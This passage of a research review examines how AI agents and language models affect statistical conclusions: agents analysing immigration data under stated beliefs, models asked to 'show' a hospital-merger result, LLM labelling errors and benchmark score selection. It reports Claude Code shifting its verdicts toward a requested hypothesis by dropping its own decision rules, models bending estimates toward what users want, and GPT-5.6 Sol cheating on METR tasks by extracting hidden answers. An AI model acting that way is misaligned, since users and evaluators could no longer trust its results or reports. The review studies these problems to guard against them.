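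The 78% is therefore weak evidence that the analyses were sound. It is better evidence that reviewers who see only the final method can't reliably tell good analyses from bad ones, which makes selection even harder to detect. The pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly, so rejecting every flawed analysis would still have left analyses supporting each conclusion.

Human teams with strong views on either side got lower scores from other researchers than moderate teams did. This doesn't conflict with the agents' pass rates, which compare one strong view with another.

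### Agents that had to plan first

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did 20 runs under neutral instructions. In another 20, the prompt began by describing the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore wanted tougher immigration laws.

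The agents had to write a research plan before running any analysis, carry it out as written, cover all six measures of support for social policy, and state whether the hypothesis was supported. They were also not allowed to "tune results".

The belief left the average estimate almost unchanged, moving it from -0.008 to -0.007 for both agents, slightly away from the belief. The agents changed some of their methods, but in unrelated ways. Claude Code tended to include more countries and use simpler models, while Codex tended to add controls on roughly the same countries. Neither clearly followed the choices that Borjas and Breznau linked to ideology in the human teams.

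Verdicts changed a little. Claude Code declared support in 5 of 20 runs instead of 2, and Codex in 4 instead of 3. A difference at least as large as Claude Code's would arise by chance about 40% of the time. But with so few runs, the experiment could easily miss a real effect. Claude Code would have needed nine supportive verdicts, compared with the original two, for the difference to be statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out that a belief doubles or triples the rate of support.

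### The same estimates, a different verdict

In a third set of runs, the prompt told the agents to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5.

| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to find support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to find support |
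|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that declared support | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Negative, significant estimates | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Code could change its verdict so easily because its estimates leaned in one direction but were inconclusive. Under neutral instructions, about 77% were not significant, 19% were negative and significant, and 4% were positive and significant. An agent can truthfully report that most of these estimates were not significant, or that most of the significant ones were negative. One run declared the hypothesis supported because 16 of its 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. That count is weaker evidence than it looks because all 18 estimates came from the same survey.

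The instruction clearly affected Claude Code's verdicts. It may also have affected both agents' estimates, although Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that it changed Claude Code's interpretation and not its estimation. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose by seven percentage points for Claude Code. For Codex, the share that were positive and significant fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The researchers take this fall as a sign that the instruction didn't steer Codex's specifications, but a search for negative results would also produce fewer positive ones. Both shifts are small enough to be due to chance.

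The researchers attribute the new verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code specified in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans. When told to find support, it did so in only 8. At least 10 of the 12 runs without such a rule declared support, compared with 2 of 9 under neutral instructions.

The paper's counts suggest that the missing rules are only part of the explanation, because losing the rule from three plans can't account for 16 extra supportive verdicts. Since 18 runs declared support, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so, whereas none of the 11 runs with a rule did under neutral instructions.

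Half of the neutral conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but only two of those written under the instruction to find support did. Claude Code apparently ignored most of the rules it had written. It openly loosened its standard in only three runs. In one of these, it acknowledged that the answer depended on how it summarised the results, then chose the more favourable summary over the non-significant test its own plan called for.

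A reader checking only the regressions would have found little wrong with these runs, but the conclusions read as if the evidence had changed completely. The human teams' views had no such effect on their verdicts. In each of the most anti-immigration and middle thirds, 2 of 24 teams declared support. But nobody had told the human teams to look for support, so the comparison can't show whether people would have resisted the instruction any better.

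### Why the experiments disagree

Besides using different models, the two experiments differed in several ways that would make a belief matter more in the one by Miao and colleagues.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Opposite beliefs | Anti-immigration belief and no stated belief |
| Mention of the belief | At the start, with a reminder in every round | At the start |
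| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | Full plan before any results |
| Main measure | One estimate that the agent picked | All estimates, and the verdict |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

The order of work is probably the most important difference. Agents that plan before seeing any results are much like the agents in the first of the ten rounds, whose beliefs hadn't yet made any difference. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many models as its plans implied, so the plans weren't a strict limit, but it had no instruction to rethink its approach after every ten models.

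The choice of measure also matters. Suppose an agent produces 50 estimates, half positive and half negative, and leads its report with one that suits its belief. The average of the 50 is the same whichever one it picks, so Alizadeh and colleagues would see no change in the estimates, while Miao and colleagues would record a biased finding. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because the averages within each round of the persona experiment also diverged.

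The prompts also differed in how strongly they encouraged the agent to follow the belief. The pro-immigration prompt told the agent that it approached empirical analysis "from this perspective" and trusted its own judgement about which findings were most credible, although Miao and colleagues say that their prompts stated only a belief. Each round then opened with a request to recall that perspective. An agent could reasonably take this as an instruction to let the belief guide its work. In the other experiment, the task description gave the agents a reason to doubt the belief, because it told them that an earlier study had found no general effect.

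Comparing two opposite beliefs also gives roughly twice the difference of comparing one belief with neutral, if each belief shifts the conclusions equally far. The newer models might be less suggestible, but neither experiment can show that because neither tested old and new models under the same instructions. Running the persona prompts in the plan-first workflow would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of seeing results along the way.

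Neither experiment strictly tests sycophancy, because the prompts assigned the belief to the agent rather than its user. An agent that argued like an anti-immigration scientist was arguably playing the part it had been given. In a stricter test, the user would say something like "I suspect immigration erodes support for welfare" without asking the agent to share that suspicion.

### When the user says what they want to show

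*Intelligence Without Integrity* comes closer to that situation, using simulated data with a known right answer. The data covered prices in six departments of 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 of the hospitals merged. After the mergers, prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and didn't change in the others, so the average increase across all six was 4.17% by the end. The increases were gradual, so a competent analysis of the whole period would find an average of about 2%.

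In the study, 14 models received the data with three versions of the request. The neutral version asked whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two said "I want to show that" they do, or that they do not, and asked the model to show it with the data. The study collected 2,160 responses, including those for a copy of the dataset relabelled as retail sales.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral request shifted their estimates the most towards the desired result when the user wanted to show no increase. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects. When the user wanted to show an increase, the best models generally reported larger estimates. Better models may be more suggestible because they can find more ways to analyse the data and are quicker to infer what the user wants. But one could equally expect a better analyst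 to recognise that the user's wishes are irrelevant.

The request to "show" a result is stronger than a passing remark. The study argues that it still shouldn't affect the assistant's estimate, because a helpful assistant can adapt only its presentation to the user's aims. But asking to be shown a result is closer to the instruction that changed Claude Code's verdicts than to the stated belief, which didn't change them.

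The study also can't distinguish a change in a model's estimate from a change in its conclusion. When a model concluded there was no effect, the study recorded the effect as zero. A model that calculated 2% both times but called it negligible when the user wanted no increase would appear to have cut its estimate from 2% to zero. Some of the recorded change could therefore be the kind of reinterpretation seen in Claude Code's immigration runs.

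The evidence that accuracy is linked to suggestibility is weaker than the evidence that models are suggestible. The study scores a model's suggestibility by how far its estimate falls as a proportion of its neutral estimate, averaged over the six departments. In three of these the true effect is zero, so an accurate model's neutral estimate is already very small. A fall from 0.4% to zero in one of them would count as a 100% drop, even though zero is the right answer. A model that starts with large errors in those departments would need a much bigger shift to get the same score.

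Better models also lost more on a separate score that combined good methods with correct answers, though they started with higher scores. The pattern may not extend to newer models, because the sample included only 14, several from the same company. In the null trials by Gunsilius and colleagues, each company's stronger model did better.

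## Can prompt choice decide a study's result when a language model labels the data?

An analyst who has a language model label texts can change the data by rewording the prompt, while one who runs regressions on a survey can't change the respondents' answers. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on this kind of labelling in the social sciences. Eighty-five recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those did not address how to validate the model.

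### How the labels change

To label texts, a researcher picks a model, writes a prompt that defines the categories, sets the temperature and specifies the answer format. A parser then converts each reply into a label, and the researcher decides what to do with replies that fit no category. A change at any of these steps can move some texts from one category to another. The same prompt can also give a different label on a second run if the temperature is above zero.

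A researcher might well put several items in one prompt just to save money, without seeing this as a choice that could affect the labels. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether a human or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. Humans presumably wrote all of them, since the reviews predate public chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of them as AI-written in any of the eight configurations that gave it one review at a time, but labelled 11 to 13 as AI-written when it received ten reviews per prompt.

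The choice of model can matter as much as the prompt. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, using the same prompts at temperature 0. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52. It was 0.85 for how positive a call was, but 0.32 for how much integrity it conveyed.

The measure with the most precise rule had the lowest agreement, at 0.23. The rule was to count words of certain kinds and divide by the length of the text. Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that explicit rules do not ensure consistent scoring. But language models are bad at counting, and these texts averaged about 3,900 words, so a clear rule might help more with other tasks.

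Some researchers have a model answer survey questions in place of people. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that this requires a similarly wide range of decisions, and that the temperature setting alone can substantially change the simulated answers.

### How label errors become findings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether fans of one football club, United, post more hostile messages than fans of another, City. The researcher has 1,000 posts from each group, and 20% of each group's posts are really hostile. United fans swear more than City fans when joking. The first prompt describes swearing as a sign of hostility. With this prompt, the model correctly labels 90% of the hostile posts in both groups, but it also labels 10% of United's harmless posts and 5% of City's as hostile.

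The model therefore labels 180 + 40 = 220 City posts as hostile and 180 + 80 = 260 United posts. This difference is statistically significant, and the researcher reports that United fans are more hostile. Two other prompts would have led to different conclusions.

| Prompt | City posts labelled hostile | United posts labelled hostile | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing is a sign of hostility | 22% | 26% | 92% | 0.036 |
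| Friendly swearing doesn't count | 22% | 22% | 94% | 1 |
| Only insults to a named person count | 22% | 18% | 92% | 0.025 |

The second prompt reduces the share of United fans' harmless posts that are mislabelled to 5%, the same as for City fans. The third does too, but United fans rarely name the person they are insulting, so the model now catches only 70% of their hostile posts. As a result, United fans appear significantly less hostile than City fans. The first and third prompts are equally accurate overall, so the researcher could not tell from an accuracy check that they support opposite findings.

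Errors that are equally common in both groups can't create a difference, but they can shrink a real one. If the model correctly labels a share *s* of the hostile posts and mislabels a share *f* of the harmless ones, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. For the second prompt this is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85, so a real gap of 4 percentage points would shrink to 3.4 and be harder to detect. Unequal errors can hide an effect completely. If 24% of City's posts and 20% of United's were really hostile, the first prompt would label 25.4% of City's posts and 26% of United's as hostile.

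Collecting more data makes a false difference look more convincing. With 10,000 posts per group, the first prompt would give a p-value below one in ten billion, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests. That correction protects against chance results, but the same prompt and model would produce this result again on a fresh sample of posts.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this problem with the records of 10,000 patients, some of whom had taken a new drug. The drug's true effect on the risk of an adverse event was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. Labels from a labeller that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes led to an estimate of 0.62. Two other labellers were about 94% accurate but missed more events in one treatment group than in the other, and their labels led to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

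Yang and Wang also had eight models relabel texts from two published studies. In one, a trial of a literacy programme, human graders' scores for the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the graders on individual essays was not the one whose effect estimate was closest to theirs.

The other study found that Russian state television linked officials to good economic news more than to bad news. Two of the eight models produced labels that reversed this finding. The original labels came from crowdworkers, who also make mistakes, so the reversal shows that the finding depends on the labeller but doesn't show which labeller is right.

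Boustanifar and Mansouri likewise ran the same regression with each of seven models' scores. The coefficient linking climate risk to stock returns ranged from -0.4 to 0.2 and was significant for only one model. If there were no relationship and the seven tests were independent, at least one would still be significant 30% of the time. Newer frontier models disagreed less with each other, but still substantially.

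### How often do conclusions come out wrong?

Baumann and colleagues measured this using 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets, covering topics such as political ideology, misinformation and humour. For each task, they divided the texts into two groups, by keyword or by information such as the author's sex, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, one of which was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos.

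They had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then compared the conclusion from each set of labels with the conclusion from human labels. The table shows the results for the best and worst models, and for labels assigned at random.

| Source of labels | False positives | Real effects missed | Real effects reversed | Overall risk of a wrong conclusion |
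|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. GPT-4o did much better than the tiny Llama model because it missed and reversed fewer real effects, but it produced just as many false positives. Random labels produced far fewer false positives because they can't systematically favour one group, as the models' errors evidently did.

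It was also easy to get a chosen result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without an effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant result. For hypotheses with a real effect, at least one combination hid the effect in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was available 69.7% of the time. Across all 18 models, the average attempt had a 29% chance of producing a false positive, compared with 5% for a valid regression.

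Those figures combine the choice of model with the choice of prompt, so they don't show what rewording alone could do. When Baumann and colleagues analysed what predicted a wrong conclusion, the type of prompt (whether it included examples, and how detailed it was) accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. Prompt choice can still do harm, because a p-hacker needs only one wording that moves the result in the desired direction, and the effects of wordings that push in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

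Some of the errors are probably trivial. If human labels gave p = 0.06 and a model's labels gave p = 0.04, the model's result counted as a false positive. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, where the false positive rate approached 70%, but they remained frequent further away. On the other hand, Baumann and colleagues dropped texts on which human annotators disagreed, so the labeling was probably easier than it would be in a real study.

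The models are also old. Newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but accuracy alone offers limited protection. In one task, Baumann and colleagues found a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion despite a score of 93% on a standard accuracy measure.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here, because a researcher can try fifty prompts on a released model in an afternoon, then preregister the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that researchers:

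1. finalise the prompt and settings on current models;
2. preregister them, along with a rule for which future models are eligible;
3. wait for the release of the first eligible model;
4. run the analysis on that model and report the result.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. The first used the set of 100 peer reviews, in which the share written by AI should be zero. The second used 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and models had to pick the day with fewer calories. The task imitated a study by a researcher who wanted to show that a diet programme had started working on the second day. There was no programme, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

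They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts were neutral and others slanted, such as one that described the diet programme as promising. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration succeeded on the next model released.

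| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that also worked on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 6 (26%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 12 (27%) |

These totals include a test preregistered on March 25, 2026, six days before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Seven hacks had worked on the previous model, but only one worked on Grok 4.20.

The diary results are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the "hacks" would not have given a researcher a significant result. With 100 pairs, chance alone can easily move the share from 50% to 53%. Thomas and colleagues note that a one-sided test would require 59% for significance, and only 2 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached that.

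About 24% of the diary combinations reached 53%. If success on one model were unrelated to success on the next, about 76% of hacks would fail to carry over. In the experiment, 73% failed to do so. This may mostly show that random fluctuations don't repeat, rather than that a real manipulation stops working.

In the review task, a hack that worked on one model was more likely than average to work on the next. Across all combinations, 12% reached the 3% threshold, but 26% of the successful hacks (six) succeeded again on the next model. Four of those six involved sending reviews in batches of ten, which several successive models seem to have handled poorly.

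The protocol also worked reasonably well in other tests. At least 60% of hacks failed even when the researchers assumed that a p-hacker would preregister the most promising configuration. When they added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a repeat measurement with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting for a new model without committing to a configuration first would not prevent hacking, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one configuration.

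The protocol works only for studies in which a language model produces the data. A new model can't provide fresh answers to an old survey, so the protocol doesn't stop an agent from searching through regressions on existing data. In a labelling study, the researcher must also fix the regression in advance. The protocol is impractical for a hospital that has to run one approved model on its own computers, or for research about a particular model. Thomas and colleagues tested it only on yes-or-no questions, with 100 items each.

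Preregistration also can't remove a bias that successive models share. If the next model also mistakes friendly swearing for hostility, the football study will report the same false difference, and readers may trust it more because the researcher preregistered the study.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

Researchers can address the bias directly by having people label a random sample of the same texts. They use the sample to measure the model's error in each group, then subtract it:

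corrected rate = model's rate on all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Human and model labels both count as 1 for "hostile" and 0 for "harmless". With the first football prompt, the model's hostility rate in the sample would on average be higher than the human rate by 2 percentage points for City and 6 for United. Subtracting these differences from the model's 22% and 26% gives the true rate of 20% for both.

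*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed a general method for estimating means, regression coefficients and other quantities. It gives valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model, and the intervals narrow as the model's predictions improve. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) presented a related method, design-based supervised learning, and tested it on 18 social science tasks. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. This second method is meant for cases where the labels are the outcome variable and all the texts are available from the start.

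The correction makes the estimate less precise, because the small human sample now limits how much the researcher can learn. The table shows the standard error of the difference between City and United in the football example.

| Labels used | Human labels needed | Standard error (percentage points) | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | 0 | 1.9 | Yes |
| Model, corrected with 200 human labels per group | 400 | 3.1 | No |
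| Human sample only | 400 | 4.0 | No |
| Humans label everything | 2,000 | 1.8 | No |

With the model's labels added, the 400 human labels are about as informative as 680 would be on their own. Even with this gain, the corrected study would detect a real difference of four points only about a quarter of the time.

If the model's labels are poor, the researcher can give them less weight. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the weight from the data, which lowers it towards zero as the model's labels become less related to the human ones. With adequate sample sizes, the corrected estimate of an average is then at least as precise as one from the human sample alone.

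Tests of these methods have given mixed results on whether the model's labels are worth using. Baumann and colleagues found that using 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% for approaches that used model labels without a correction. A corrected method had a rate of about 5% with the same number of human labels. However, corrected methods missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than simply mixing human and model labels did. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that used the model.

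*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion on four datasets. On average, both prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning came closer to the reference result than a small set of expert labels alone. Some of the disagreement may arise because this study measured how close the estimates were, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about significance, and a correction can improve an estimate without making it significant.

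Choosing which texts people label can make estimates more precise for the same number of human labels. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) proposes sending people more of the texts on which the model reports low confidence. The researcher has to record each text's chance of selection and adjust for it, or these texts will count too much. Optional stopping is a problem with human labels too, and *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid when the researcher looks at the results before deciding whether to collect more labels.

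All of this assumes that the human labels are right. If the human coders also mistake United's jokes for hostility, the correction will preserve the error. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes comparing at least three imperfect labels for each text instead of relying on a trusted set. But if three models all misread the same jokes, comparing their labels won't reveal the mistake.

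A correction also doesn't limit the number of attempts, as Thomas and colleagues point out. A researcher could still correct the labels from ten prompts and report the smallest p-value, though each attempt would have about a 5% chance of a false positive instead of 29%. Preregistering for the next model prevents that search but doesn't remove any shared bias. A labelling study is therefore better protected if it also commits in advance to a random sample of a fixed size for humans to label.

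## How much can benchmark scores be raised by choosing settings?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The tester chooses how many worked examples, if any, to include in the prompt, how many attempts the model gets at each question, and how to parse its answers. A parser that recognises only a bare "B" will count "The answer is B" as wrong. For an agent, the tester also chooses the harness and the time and memory allowed for each task. A developer who trains the model also sets its hyperparameters.

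Developers also decide which benchmarks to show. Suppose two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, and each has an even chance of beating the other on any one of them. If the results are independent, each developer has a 95% chance of getting at least three wins to put in a launch announcement.

### The best of *N* equally good settings

Suppose a developer tries *N* settings that are all equally good, so their scores differ only by luck, and reports the highest. If the luck follows a normal distribution, a single score is less than *x* standard deviations above average with probability Φ(*x*), the normal distribution function. All *N* independent scores fall below that level with probability Φ(*x*)ᴺ. The average of the highest score follows from this:

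expected gain in standard deviations = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral is over all values of *x*. For two settings, the integral equals 1/√π, or about 0.56. Larger values of *N* require a computer.

If a model's true accuracy is 60% on a 500-question test, the standard error of one score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

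| Settings tried (*N*) | Expected gain (standard deviations) | Gain on the 500-question test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.1 |

If every setting has a true accuracy of 60%, the best of 20 runs would score about 64% on average. Going from 20 runs to 1,000 would add only three more points.

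### Why runs on the same questions gain less

The last column assumes that each run gets its own random set of 500 questions. In practice, developers nearly always reuse the same questions. If those questions happen to suit the model, every run benefits equally, so picking the best run does not increase that gain.

Suppose the model always gets 250 of the 500 questions right and 150 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 100. Its average score is still 60%, but only those 100 questions vary between runs. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25) / 500, or 1 point, and the best of 20 runs gains 1.9 points instead of 4.1.

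Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for coding agents to fix. They ran each combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times. In one combination, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, half of what would be expected if the questions were independent. Its best run scored 65.0%, a gain of 1.5 points over the average, compared with the 1.7 points the formula predicts for the best of ten runs.

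*AgentLens* (2026) ran one configuration of a coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, so any variation in its score came from the other 16.

Scores vary between runs even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model deterministic. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at this setting, because rounding and how servers batch requests can slightly change a model's output, and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. A two-point improvement between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real gain. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their power analysis requires about nine runs to detect a two-point gain and about 36 for a one-point gain.

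### Settings that matter more than luck

The settings considered so far have all been equally good, but real settings often aren't, and early measurements of prompt sensitivity found large differences. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that subtle changes in prompt formatting moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The typical effect was much smaller. GPT-3.5 had a spread of up to 56 points, but the median spread was 6.4.

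*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using changes that left the right answer the same. Typos and other word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points on average and GPT-5's, with minimal reasoning, by up to 9.3. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude's score by 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. In 63% of cases, a single type of change altered the ranking of the models.

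These changes to the prompt could lower a score more than they could raise it, so they would be more useful for making a competitor's model look bad than for improving a developer's own score. Averaged over the types of change, the best version scored less than 0.4 points above the original prompt for both models. Adding spaces, quotation marks or similar characters around the prompt made a larger difference, with the best version scoring about 1.5 points above the original for Claude and 0.8 for GPT-5. However, Romanou and colleagues were imitating the noise in ordinary users' writing, and a deliberate search for a better prompt might gain more. They also ran each version only once, so some of the variation is due to chance.

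The choice of prompt may not matter on a test that is easy enough for the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models questions from the American law school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona or with a constrained answer format. Frontier models scored 97% to 99% in all three conditions. But a model that already gets 98% right can gain at most two points, so this doesn't show that the models would be as stable on a harder test.

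Agents depend on more settings, and some of these have large effects. The table gives three examples from Bjarnason and colleagues, each averaged over ten runs.

| Choice | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 or 1.0 | DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 31.4% |
| One attempt per task, or any success in five | DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| R2E-Gym harness or nano-agent harness | Devstral-2 | 34.9% | 63.5% |

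None of the higher scores is wrong. DeepSWE-preview's developers recommend the higher temperature, and counting any success in five attempts is reasonable if the user can tell which attempt worked. But a reader who mistook 52.9% for a first-attempt score would badly overestimate the model, which solved only 15.5% of tasks on every one of its five attempts.

Even the memory limit can affect a benchmark score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The model scored six points higher with unlimited resources than when the system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount. Some of the stopped tasks had exceeded it only during a brief spike in memory use. Generous limits also let the agent install large software packages and try approaches that would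 otherwise have failed. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under three points unless the setups match.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another wins against it about 64% of the time.

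In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many private variants on the site and published the score of only the one they released. They counted 27 private variants tested from January to March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 by Google. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and it ranked second on the leaderboard.

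To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper inconsistently puts these at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

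LMArena's operators disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In their own simulation, testing 50 variants raised the best score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and they argued that even this gain would disappear as new users voted. They also pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, and that any developer could test variants under a policy published in March 2024.

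The operators' figure is roughly consistent with the best-of-*N* formula. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would gain about 14. The gain is larger with fewer votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would gain about 22. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Adding 2,000 new votes to the first 1,000 would reduce the 22-point gain to about 7.

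The criticism applies even though the margins of error overlap, because a developer who picks the highest of several scores benefits from differences within the margin of error.

Variants can also differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, argues that this isn't a problem, because helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is true if the variant that wins on Arena is also better elsewhere. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena complained that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it had tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". New votes can't correct for this kind of tuning, because new voters will probably have much the same tastes as the earlier ones.

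Willison also objected that unpublished scores hide how well a company's models usually do. Singh and colleagues proposed publishing every score and capping the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Under the April 2026 policy, developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

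### One model with several published scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two headline scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

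ARC Prize also tried six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, so reporting the best of the six made little difference there.

OpenAI had already argued for the second kind of harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses both settings in its products, so the higher score probably better reflects the performance its customers get. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models because it gives every model the same interface.

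Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the improvement was still huge, but the mistaken comparison overstated it by 37 points. TNW could correct the mistake only because ARC Prize had published and labelled both of Astra's scores.

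The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, so the result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

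| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, but its standard rule existed before the test, so nobody can have chosen it to raise or lower this model's score. If METR had published only the last figure, readers would have credited the model with a time horizon 24 times as long and could not have known that the difference came from a judgement about cheating. Because METR published all three, readers can compare the model with others under the same rule and see how uncertain the result is.

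Disclosing the final settings isn't enough if the researcher tried many others first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to give answers closer to a number they have just seen. She ran 2,430 versions of the test, varying the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number. A researcher could pick three models that agreed, describe their settings accurately and present the agreement as a robustness check. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development.

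### Tuning one's own method more than the baseline

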